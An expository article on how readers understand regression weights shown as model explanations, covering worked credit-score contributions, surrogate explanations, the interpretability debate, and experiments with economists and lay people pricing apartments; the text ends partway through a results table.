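# How people understand linear and logistic regression weights shown as explanations

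## What a weight says and how understanding is tested

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a flat, from facts about the case, called features. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called a weight or coefficient, and adds up the results. A fitting procedure picks the weights that bring these sums as close as possible to the outcomes in past data. Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. Its sum is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the event happens to the probability that it doesn't, and must be converted into a probability.

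Linear and logistic regression have a reputation for being interpretable because anyone can print the weights and read them. The American credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for training its credit models by logistic regression, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested whether members of the public, economists, people who build AI systems, and doctors understand a model correctly after reading its weights.

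### A worked credit score

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

points = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands of pounds − 15 × missed payments − 0.3 × percentage of credit limit used

The 20 is the intercept, the starting amount that every applicant gets. An applicant who earns £40,000, has missed two payments and uses half of her credit limit scores 20 + 20 − 30 − 15 = −5 points. On average, applicants earn £35,000, have missed 0.5 payments and use 40% of their limit, which gives 20 + 17.5 − 7.5 − 12 = 18 points. So she is 23 points below average. Multiplying each weight by the difference between her value and the average shows how much each feature contributes to that gap.

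| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousands) | 0.5 | 40 | 35 | +2.5 |
| Missed payments | −15 | 2 | 0.5 | −22.5 |
| Credit limit used (%) | −0.3 | 50 | 40 | −3 |
| Score | | −5 | 18 | −23 |

The figures in the last column are contributions, and they add up exactly to the gap. Almost all of the gap comes from the missed payments.

A feature's contribution depends on what the applicant is compared with. If we multiply weights by values without subtracting the average, income contributes +20 and credit use −15, so income looks like the bigger factor. Compared with the average applicant, income contributes +2.5 and credit use −3, so credit use looks bigger. Both calculations are correct. The plain products add up to the drop from 20 points to her score of −5, and the differences add up to the 23 points by which she falls below the average.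 When contributions are measured from the average, a feature on which a person is exactly average contributes zero, however large its weight. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a person of average height and body weight.

The weights are the same for everybody. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) uses "importance" for a feature's weight and "influence" for its effect in one case, and illustrates the difference with university marks. A course's credits are its weight in every student's final average, but how far the course pulls a particular student's average up or down also depends on the mark that student got.

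It is tempting to rank features by the size of their weights, and this goes wrong in two ways. Weights depend on units. If the lender records income in single pounds, the income weight becomes 0.0005, and a reader who sees 0.0005 next to 15 will probably conclude that income hardly matters, although every applicant's score is the same as before. If the lender records credit use as a fraction of the limit, its weight becomes −30, now the largest in the model, and our applicant's contribution from it is still −3. (Statisticians can rescale every feature by its typical spread, which removes the accident of units, but then "one unit" no longer means a pound or a payment.)

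Even with the units fixed, a small weight can have a large effect when it multiplies a large difference. For an applicant with an income of £100,000 and one missed payment, income contributes +32.5 with a weight of 0.5, while the missed payment contributes only −7.5 with a weight of −15. Statistics courses teach the formula with its slopes and intercept, but seeing why one case's prediction is unusually high or low takes extra work. *Visualizing Linear Prediction* (2024) proposes a chart called the grill plot to help with this.

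Readers can also learn only a limited amount about borrowers from these numbers. The weight of −15 means that two applicants who match on income and credit use, but differ by one missed payment, get scores 15 points apart. This describes the formula and does not show that missing a payment causes anything. Lipton points out that people can improve a credit rating by asking for a higher limit while spending as before. In the example, doubling the limit would take our applicant from 50% used to 25% and add 7.5 points, without changing her debts or her ability to pay them. A weight also depends on which other features are in the model, and it can even change sign when features are correlated.

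### Weights that belong to a stand-in

The credit score's explanation and its model are the same set of numbers. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Many charts that look just like the last column of the table do not show the model itself, because the model is a neural network or a collection of hundreds of decision trees, with no short list of weights to print.

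For such models, software produces an attribution, a list or chart of how much each feature moved one prediction. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method divides the difference between the actual prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. For a linear model whose features vary independently, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so SHAP would reproduce the +2.5, −22.5 and −3 above. When features are correlated, the result depends on the version of SHAP. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that one version can credit a feature whose weight is zero because that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

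A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. LIME, for example, feeds the complex model many variations of one case and fits a small linear model to the outputs. The reader sees the weights of this linear model, not those of the complex model.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), argues that a surrogate has to be wrong somewhere, since if it matched everywhere nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which ones. It can also agree on nearly every output and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear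 model to COMPAS scores, found that it gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that criminal history and age are both correlated with race, so the weight describes the linear model and could appear even if COMPAS never uses race. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, because its formula is secret.

### Whether linear models are interpretable by nature

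Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. Such a model provides its own faithful explanation. A judge who can read the formula can also see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. She thinks the supposed loss of accuracy is mostly a myth when the data consist of meaningful features. In her own project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and then repairing the data brought much larger gains.

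Her favourite kind of linear model is the scoring system, which has few features and whole-number weights. She reproduces one that predicts the risk of arrest within three years of release. It has five items, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9% and a total of 4 to 95.3%. According to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), scoring systems are appealing in practice because users only need to add, subtract and multiply a few numbers.

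Lipton doubts that linear models are interpretable just because they are linear, since "interpretable" has several distinct meanings. One is that a person can hold the whole model in mind and work through the calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails that test, and a small neural network might do better. Another is that each part makes intuitive sense on its own. Linear models often fail that too, because they may need heavily engineered features to compete on accuracy, and a weight on a quantity nobody can picture explains little. Weights are also fragile. For example, vaccination can have a positive or negative association with flu risk depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton does grant linear models a third kind of transparency, which is that we understand the fitting procedure and can prove that it reaches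 a unique solution. This is useful to statisticians but not much use to a rejected loan applicant.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) offers a formal reply to Lipton. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about why an input got its classification are computationally easier to answer. By this definition, and under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, linear models and trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. But the proof is about a computer's effort, and it is hard to see how it applies to a loan officer reading a printout.

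Rudin and Lipton are closer than their titles suggest. Rudin's claim covers sparse models because, she argues, people can handle only about seven things at once, so she, like Lipton, would not defend a linear model with thousands of features. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) calls plain linear models too simple for many problems. A linear model has to change the risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, whereas that risk should fall with age and then level off. She now recommends additive models that give each feature its own curve, optimised decision trees, and scorecards. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) add in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to.

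Neither side supplies a controlled test on readers. Rudin does cite experience from New York, where power engineers looked at her logistic regression models and their comments exposed problems in the data. This is evidence, but it concerns experts working alongside the people who built the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) propose to settle such questions by measuring behaviour. They treat interpretability as a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers can vary the things that might affect it, such as the number of features or whether the weights are visible, and then measure what people manage to do.

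### What the experiments measure

People can manage, or fail to manage, several different things. The experiments mostly measure one or more of these five:

- Comprehension is giving correct answers to questions about what an explanation says and does not say. Asked whether a higher credit limit would make our applicant more likely to repay, a reader with good comprehension answers that the weights don't settle it.
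- Simulation is predicting the model's output. With a third missed payment our applicant would get −20 points. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues score it as |m − u|, where m is the model's output and u is the person's guess at that output.
- Error detection is noticing that a particular output is wrong and correcting for it. If a clerk types 20 missed payments in place of 2, the formula returns −275, and somebody ought to stop and look.
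- Trust is what people say about their confidence in the model, usually on a five- or seven-point scale.
- Reliance is how far their decisions actually follow it. One measure is the distance between the person's final answer and the model's. Another, weight of advice, takes the person's answers before and after seeing the output and computes |after − before| / |m − before|. Someone who would have given the applicant 10 points, sees the model's −5 and settles on 1 has moved 9 points out of a possible 15, a weight of advice of 0.6.

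There is no strong reason to expect people who are better at simulating a model to be better at catching its errors. Simulating the credit score takes only arithmetic, and someone who simulates a faulty model perfectly will reproduce its faults. Catching an error requires knowledge from outside the formula, such as the fact that hardly anyone misses 20 payments.

Experiments support this, though several of the clearest did not use linear models. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, with a heatmap marking the part of each curve that supposedly mattered. Of the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully correct, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions, but only 12 of those 23 could then name the rule the AI used. Some of the others may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since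 shapes in a curve are hard to describe. Still, predicting a model's decisions well doesn't guarantee that a person can state what the model is doing. People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide. Among those shown badly misplaced heatmaps, performance was close to chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

People can even trust an AI more when its explanations leave them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs. It explained its judgements with either a list of ingredients or photographs of similar meals. People who had to predict the AI's answer got 64% right with either explanation. A different group had to judge the meals themselves. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time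 with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredients, yet they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. The researchers suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it. That should apply to a list of weights at least as much as to a list of ingredients.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 online workers bar charts for two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. Depending on the group, the bars came from one of two kinds of linear regression (ridge and lasso, which both shrink the weights during fitting), from SHAP, or from a random number generator. Workers chose correctly 50.9% of the time with ridge, 54.2% with lasso, 61.6% with SHAP and 54.8% with the random bars.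 Those who saw random bars probably did better than chance because the screen also showed each model's error on the example, which often revealed the answer. The ranking varied across versions of the data, with ridge first on one (55.1%) and last on another (46.7%). So on this task the linear weights helped slightly at best. The number of features shown made no detectable difference, although a shorter formula is easier to simulate.

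Relying more on a model is good only when the model is right. A clerk who accepts every score from a model that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without having judged anything. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. They found 22 studies that measured it objectively, 20 of them with novices. They also warn against using trust ratings as a substitute, since a person may distrust a system and still have to follow it. Few studies in medicine measure reliance of any kind. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 24 studies under understanding of the model's behaviour and two under reliance.

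## Economists reading a regression table

In *The illusion of predictability*, Soyer and Hogarth (2012) tested 257 academic economists, who should be among the best readers of regression weights because they publish them regularly. The test used the simplest case, a linear regression with one feature. The economists did well on a question about the average but badly on questions about what would happen to one person.

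According to a working-paper version, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), Soyer and Hogarth emailed 3,013 faculty members at economics departments around the world, and 9% completed the survey. About three quarters of respondents used regression in their own work. Respondents had no time limit and could use a calculator or computer.

The survey described a costly choice X and the payoff Y that it brings, with a regression fitted to 1,000 observations:

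Y = 0.32 + 1.001 × X

The weight's standard error, 0.033, appeared below it and measures how precisely the data estimate the weight. The table also gave R², the share of the variation in Y that the model accounts for, as 0.50. A second version had noisier data, with a weight of 1.02 and an R² of 0.25. Respondents were told to assume that the model was a very good approximation of reality, so they had no reason to answer cautiously out of doubt about the model.

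Some economists saw only the usual table of results. Others also got a scatter plot of the 1,000 observations and the residual spread, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between actual payoffs and the model's predictions. A third group got the scatter plot alone. All of them answered four questions:

1. How large must X be for a person to have a 95% chance of a payoff above zero?
2. How large must X be for a person to have a 95% chance of a higher payoff than somebody with X = 0?
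3. The 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from 0.936 to 1.067. If a person has X = 1, what is the chance that the payoff exceeds 0.936?
4. What is the chance that this person's payoff exceeds 1.001?

### From the weight to one person's chances

With X = 10 in the first question, the model predicts a payoff of 0.32 + 10.01 = 10.33. Individual payoffs scatter around this prediction, and a reader can calculate the spread from the table. The standard deviation of Y was 40.78 and the model leaves half of the variance unexplained, so the residual standard deviation is 40.78 × √0.5, or about 29. The prediction is therefore only 0.36 residual standard deviations above zero. If the scatter follows the normal distribution, as the survey specified, the chance of a positive payoff is 64%.

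For a 95% chance of a positive payoff, the predicted payoff has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The standard deviation here is 29, so the predicted payoff has to be 1.645 × 29 = 47.7, which requires an X of about 47.

The answer to the second question is a larger X because the other person's payoff also varies. The difference between two independent payoffs has a standard deviation of √(29² + 29²), or about 41, so X has to be about 67. With X = 10, the chance of getting a higher payoff than someone who did nothing is 60%.

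(This 60% is not the chance that the ten units helped. In the model each unit adds 1.001 to everybody's payoff, and luck does the rest, so a person with X = 10 who ends up behind would have been further behind without it. Whether real people all get the same effect is a separate matter, which an ordinary regression assumes and doesn't test.)

The answers to the last two questions are 51% and 50%. With a spread of 29, it makes almost no difference whether the threshold is 0.936 or 1.001.

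In *A closer look at "How economists get tripped up by statistics"* (2012), Laurie Samuels, a statistician at Vanderbilt University, checked the first answer by simulating similar data. She estimated about 50 from the scatter plot, then got 56 from the textbook formula for a prediction interval. She had split the 5% between unusually low and unusually high payoffs, but only low payoffs count as failures here. When she put all 5% at the low end, she got 47. Her formula also allowed for uncertainty about the fitted line, which Soyer and Hogarth's shortcut ignores, but this made no visible difference to the answer.

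### What the economists answered

The table below shows the share of answers that were far off. The first figure in each cell is for the model with an R² of 0.50, and the second is for the noisier model.

| Answer | Results table | Table and scatter plot | Scatter plot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: X below 10 (correct: 47; 82) | 72%; 67% | 61%; 41% | 3%; 7% |
| Question 2: X below 10 (correct: 67; 116) | 68%; 70% | 67%; 47% | 3%; 15% |
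| Question 3: chance above 80% (correct: 51%) | 60%; 63% | 63%; 49% | 9%; 7% |

Most economists shown the standard table thought a small X would nearly guarantee a positive payoff, and a majority thought any positive X would be enough. On the fourth question, where the correct answer was 50%, between 84% and 93% of each group answered correctly. Soyer and Hogarth take this as a sign that people were paying attention, but it is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who thinks only about the uncertainty in the weight would also answer 50%.

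Soyer and Hogarth found that, with only the results table, 12 of 45 people answered correctly overall for the less noisy model and 13 of 45 for the noisier one. With a scatter plot added, the counts were 16 of 49 and 21 of 38. The 2012 abstract states that adding graphs did not improve the answers, which seems too strong for the noisier model, although the groups are small. About half of the people who had the plot and the residual spread still answered as if they had seen neither.

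The economists who got only the plot complained that they had too little information and could only guess, but their guesses were much better than the answers the other groups calculated. They took about six minutes on average, compared with about seven and a half for the group with both the table and the plot, and about eleven for the group with only the table.

Economists who were senior or often used regression did no better than others, but some specialists did. 25 of 49 econometricians (51%), 9 of 16 financial economists (56%) and 7 of 11 statisticians (64%) answered correctly, compared with 35% of everyone who saw a results table.

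### A precise average and scattered outcomes

Answers to the third question show most clearly that respondents mistook uncertainty about the weight for uncertainty about the outcome. The question was about one person's payoff, but most respondents gave answers like 97% or 98%. Those answers would be correct if the question had been how confident we are that one unit of X adds more than 0.936 on average.

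In a regression with one feature, the two are connected by a simple formula:

standard error of the weight ≈ residual spread / (standard deviation of X × √n)

where n is the number of observations. Here that is 29 / (28.12 × √1,000), which gives the 0.033 in the table. With 100,000 observations the standard error would fall to 0.0033, and the residual spread would still be 29. So a researcher with enough data can estimate an average effect as precisely as she likes without getting any better at predicting what happens to an individual. The weight in the survey is 30 standard errors from zero, which looks like near-certainty, and it is near-certainty about the average.

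The noisier version of the survey supports this reading. Taking the scatter into account would have raised the answer to the first question from 47 to 82, but among economists who saw only the table, the share answering "below 10" hardly changed.

Economists rarely see the residual spread, which they need to judge how far outcomes fall from a regression's predictions. Soyer and Hogarth checked issues of four leading economics journals from 1998 to 2007 and found 111 articles that used linear regression. Ten gave the residual spread and 42 had a scatter plot. In 45 of the 111, readers couldn't calculate the spread because R² or the standard deviation of the outcome was missing.

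The economists' answers are partly defensible because their work is usually about averages. If a government gets 1,000 people to choose X = 10, their average payoff will be about 10.33, with a spread of less than 1, and will almost certainly be positive. Economists who are used to policy questions may have answered a question about that average. But the survey asked about an individual, and the people who saw only the plot had no trouble with it. The low response rate is a more serious limitation, because nobody knows how the other 91% would have done.

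### The commentaries and the choice of remedy

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the survey with commentaries. In one of them, *Illusions in Regression Analysis*, Armstrong (2011) accepts the finding and argues that the problems with regression statistics go further. He cites a model that the economist Milton Friedman built during the Second World War to predict how long turbine-blade alloys would last. The model had a high R² and statistically significant weights, and it predicted that two new alloys would survive for several hundred hours. In the laboratory, one broke after about two hours and the other after about three. Armstrong also ran a standard variable-selection procedure on random numbers and got a model with eight variables and an adjusted R² of 0.85.

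These are failures of the model, whereas Soyer and Hogarth's economists misread a model that was assumed to be correct. Real users face both problems, so the survey probably understates how overconfident readers of weights can be. Armstrong wants software to report by default how well a model predicts cases it wasn't fitted to, with a warning label next to the button for the traditional statistics. This would address both problems, since errors on new cases include the scatter.

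Hogarth and Soyer (2012) replied in *Response to Commentaries on 'The illusion of predictability'*. The remedy in their original paper is milder than Armstrong's. They would keep both the table and the graph, because their respondents strongly disliked getting the graph alone, and add a link to an online simulator where readers can enter a value of X and watch the payoffs vary. They also reject the idea that readers should simply know better, arguing that someone should first show that experts can do what is expected of them.

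Armstrong also repeats the common advice to replace significance tests with confidence intervals. He cites an experiment in which 95% of researchers who thought in terms of intervals interpreted a set of results correctly, against 40% of those who relied on significance. Confidence intervals may help people decide whether an effect exists, but later experiments found that they can worsen judgments about what will happen to one person.

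### The same confusion among other readers

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked about 2,400 online workers to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder furthest wins 250 "Ice Dollars". The workers could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for a standard one. A regression with "special boulder" as a yes-no feature would give that feature a weight of 4. Single slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder beats a standard one 57% of the time.

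Participants who saw a chart with error bars showing the confidence interval of each average put their chance of winning at 86%. Those who saw bars covering 95% of individual slides put it at 67%. The first group would pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder and the second would pay 50, although the improvement in the odds was worth 17.50. Describing both intervals in the caption narrowed the gap in what people would pay but didn't close it. Confidence intervals also didn't help people tell a small effect from a large one. When the researchers raised the true chance of winning to 76% in a second experiment, estimates rose by only 3 percentage points among people who saw confidence intervals, compared with 10 among those who saw the bars for individual slides.

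Those participants were lay people, but *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the precision of the averages, the variability of individual outcomes, or both, and judged how large and important the effects were. Experts who saw only the precision could overestimate the effects substantially. Those who saw both were more accurate, and their other impressions of the results were on average no different, so showing the variability as well doesn't appear to make a finding look less worthwhile.

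Readers who see the scatter can misjudge the size of an effect in either direction. Hofman and colleagues' participants still overestimated the small effect, while people using several such charts in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) underestimated effects by 9 to 15 percentage points on average.

The newest test also found a limited benefit. In *Not a panacea*, Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues (2026) gave 121 medical students three invented research abstracts, with or without standard deviations and a standardised effect size. The extra numbers clearly reduced misreadings in only one of the three. That abstract compared two groups of 7,500 patients and reported a highly significant difference of just 0.12 standard deviations, the same pattern that misled the economists. With a difference that small, a random member of one group has a higher value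 than a random member of the other only about 53% of the time. In the versions with extra numbers, the group means in this abstract also contradicted the text. Cholesterol was slightly higher in the patients whose cholesterol the drug had supposedly lowered, but none of the students mentioned this in their comments.

### One borrower, one patient

Suppose a lender finds, from a million past loans, that each missed payment lowers the share of a loan that people repay by 5 percentage points, give or take 0.1. Individual shares vary around the prediction roughly in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 25 points. An applicant with one missed payment will then repay a larger share than an otherwise identical applicant with none about 44% of the time. The average difference across ten thousand such pairs will be very close to 5 points, so the weight is an excellent guide to pricing a portfolio,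 though a poor basis for telling an applicant what she will do. A table of contributions like the one for the credit score earlier doesn't show this variation, so a loan officer who has only that table can't know how large it is.

Hiding the spread within groups can also affect how people judge the groups' members. In *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022), readers of charts about social outcomes were more inclined to attribute differences between groups to the people in them when the charts showed only averages than when they showed the spread.

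Doctors often deal with yes-or-no outcomes, where the scatter takes a different form. If a drug reliably cuts the risk of a stroke by a fifth, a patient whose risk was 5% now has a risk of 4%. Of a hundred such patients, one avoids a stroke because of the drug, four have one anyway, and ninety-five would not have had one either way. Doctors seem to find it hard to judge how likely a treatment is to help an individual patient. In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* (2021), a survey of 542 clinicians, most overestimated the chance that common treatments would help, and those who gave higher estimates were more likely to treat such patients in their own practice. British family doctors overestimated harms as well as benefits in *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, so optimism about medicine can't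 be the whole explanation. Neither survey varied how the evidence was displayed, and some of these doctors may never have known the trial results.

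## Lay people using a visible model of apartment prices

The economists in Soyer and Hogarth's study read a regression table but didn't have to make a decision based on it. At work, people more often see a model's weights next to its prediction and have to decide whether to follow the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) studied this situation in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

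Showing people the weights of a simple model helped them predict its output. In the comparison the researchers had planned, they didn't follow the model more closely when it was worth following. In three of the four experiments, they were also worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong.

### The same predictions on four displays

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. The researchers took sales from 2013 to 2015 from the property website StreetEasy and fitted a linear regression with two features:

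price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so they would have seen $1.0 million.

The researchers then built a second model, which kept these three numbers and added weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both models accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. For the main part of the experiment, they used only apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. Everybody saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

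The model had either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group.

Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment, even if their model used only two. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, where a person has information that the model doesn't use. For example, a formula may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a regular has just broken a leg should overrule it.

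Participants started with ten practice apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price. They then saw twelve new apartments and were not told the real prices. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The first ten had ordinary layouts, but the last two had unusual layouts for which the model's predictions were far too high.

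The table shows averages from the first experiment. The first three columns of figures cover the ten ordinary apartments, and the last column covers the more unusual of the two odd apartments, for which the model predicted a price of $1.5 million.

| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Distance of own estimate from the real price | Estimate for the odd apartment |
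|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48m |
| 8 features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38m |
| 2 features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36m |
| 8 features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25m |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

### Ordinary apartments

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly the best at simulating it, as the researchers had predicted. But their average error was $132,000, which is large for people who could see the whole formula. Anyone who did the multiplication would have been within $50,000 every time, because rounding would have been the only source of error. Many participants must have been estimating by eye or not using the formula at all.

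People seem to have guessed the model's predictions less accurately when they saw eight weights than when they saw none. Their guesses were off by $261,000 on average, compared with $206,000 and $239,000 in the groups with hidden weights, who could learn about the model only from the practice apartments. The researchers decided to compare the group that saw eight weights with the other three after seeing the data, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment.

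The researchers had also predicted that people would stay closer to a two-feature model with visible weights than to an eight-feature model with hidden ones. People's estimates differed from the model's by $155,000 in the first case and $151,000 in the second, a gap that chance could easily explain. Although participants who saw the two-feature model's weights didn't follow it more closely, they said they were more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This comparison was post hoc too, and the difference in confidence shrank to almost nothing in the second experiment.

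Having a model cut participants' average error from $331,000 to around $235,000, whatever the display. But the model's own average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000, so participants would have done better to copy its predictions than to adjust them. Differences between the four displays were small, at most $16,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. People who saw a model with eight visible weights did worst, again according to a post hoc comparison.

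The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same. People who saw a model with two visible weights were off by $12,000 when guessing its prediction, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. Their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of the other groups.

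### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The researchers invented the last apartment. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-feature model valued it like this:

3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would predict $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms that have to fit into the same small space. Nobody can know what the three-bathroom apartment would sell for, since it doesn't exist, but $1.5 million is surely too much.

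Participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its price than those who did not. Their estimates averaged $1.48 million with two features and $1.38 million with eight, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million when the weights were hidden. Showing the weights therefore raised the average estimate by about $125,000, or 8% of the model's price. The researchers had expected people who could see "$350,000 per bathroom" to be more likely to notice the problem with the model's price, although their registered hypothesis was only that the groups would differ.

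Before the second experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that visible weights would make people worse at correcting the model, and the results matched it. The model's price was now $150,000, and people's estimates were $146,000 and $136,000 with visible weights and $132,000 and $122,000 with hidden ones. This is stronger evidence than the first result because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect in advance. A British experiment on explanations of credit decisions later found a similar pattern.

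The other odd apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million. People without a model estimated the real price more accurately than people with one. Among people with a model, those who could see its weights were less accurate in both experiments. But the researchers had planned to test how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, and on that measure they found no significant difference between visible and hidden weights. The two measures should mostly agree, because an estimate between the real price and the model's prediction gets closer to one as it moves away from the other. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the main evidence against visible weights comes from the invented apartment.

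These two experiments also had a weakness: they measured correction as the absolute distance from the model's price. Someone who valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.7 million, above the model's price, would therefore count as having corrected the model by $200,000. The group averages show that people mostly went below the model's price, and the fourth experiment fixed the problem by counting only downward moves as corrections.

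### Asking for an estimate first

When someone's estimate is close to the model's, they may have followed the model or may already have had a similar price in mind. To tell these apart, the third experiment used weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

Suppose the model predicts $1,000,000 and two people both settle on $950,000. One of them had first said $900,000, so she moved $50,000 out of a possible $100,000, and her weight of advice is 0.5. The other had first said $600,000. He moved $350,000 out of a possible $400,000, which gives 0.875. They end up equally close to the model, but he relied on it much more. (If somebody's first estimate equals the model's prediction, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers left such cases out.)

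The 1,000 participants in this experiment estimated all twelve prices before they heard anything about a model. Then they went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's prediction for each, and gave a final answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose this order after a pilot in which people finished one apartment before starting the next. In the pilot, participants who saw a model with two visible weights soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had apparently learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot and were applying them to new apartments. This meant the pilot couldn't properly measure how much people followed the model's advice, but it is good evidence that people can learn a short formula from using it.

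Average weight of advice was 0.64 with two visible weights and 0.60 with eight hidden ones. This was the planned comparison, and the difference was not significant. The paper's main text concludes that visible weights don't make people follow a model more.

However, when the appendix compares all four groups together, people who saw the weights had a higher average weight of advice (p = 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). Both groups with visible weights averaged 0.64, while those with hidden weights averaged 0.55 with two features and 0.60 with eight. Much of the difference comes from the people with two features and hidden weights, who may have been put off because the model used only two of the eight facts on the screen and they couldn't see how. In the first experiment, the same kind of comparison found that people who saw the weights stayed slightly further from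 the model. Visible weights therefore seem to have small effects on reliance that change direction with the procedure, rather than none.

A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert". Their weight of advice was 0.61, practically the same as that of people who knew the predictions came from a model.

In the third experiment, the harm from visible weights disappeared on the odd apartments, and people who saw the weights corrected the model about as much as people who didn't. The researchers suggest two reasons, both related to participants having first priced the apartment themselves. Someone who has already priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms has probably noticed the bathrooms. Participants also had their own first estimate in view when giving a final answer, whereas in the first two experiments they had their guess at the model's prediction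 in view. People tend to stay near a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In those earlier experiments, participants who could simulate the model well would have had a number near $1.5 million in front of them, while those with hidden weights tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

The third experiment can't separate these two reasons. It also had three practice apartments instead of ten, and it used different people at a different time, so the comparison with the first two experiments is not randomised.

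### Warning people about the odd apartments

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction, so that nobody could anchor on their guess. It used only the two-feature model, and half of the participants saw the model's weights. Half of those who saw the weights, and half of those who didn't, got a red warning next to the odd apartments. It said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that participants should take this into account.

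There were two odd apartments this time. One was the invented apartment from before. The other was stranger still, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million. The average estimates were:

| Apartment | Warning | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | No | $1.43m | $1.32m |
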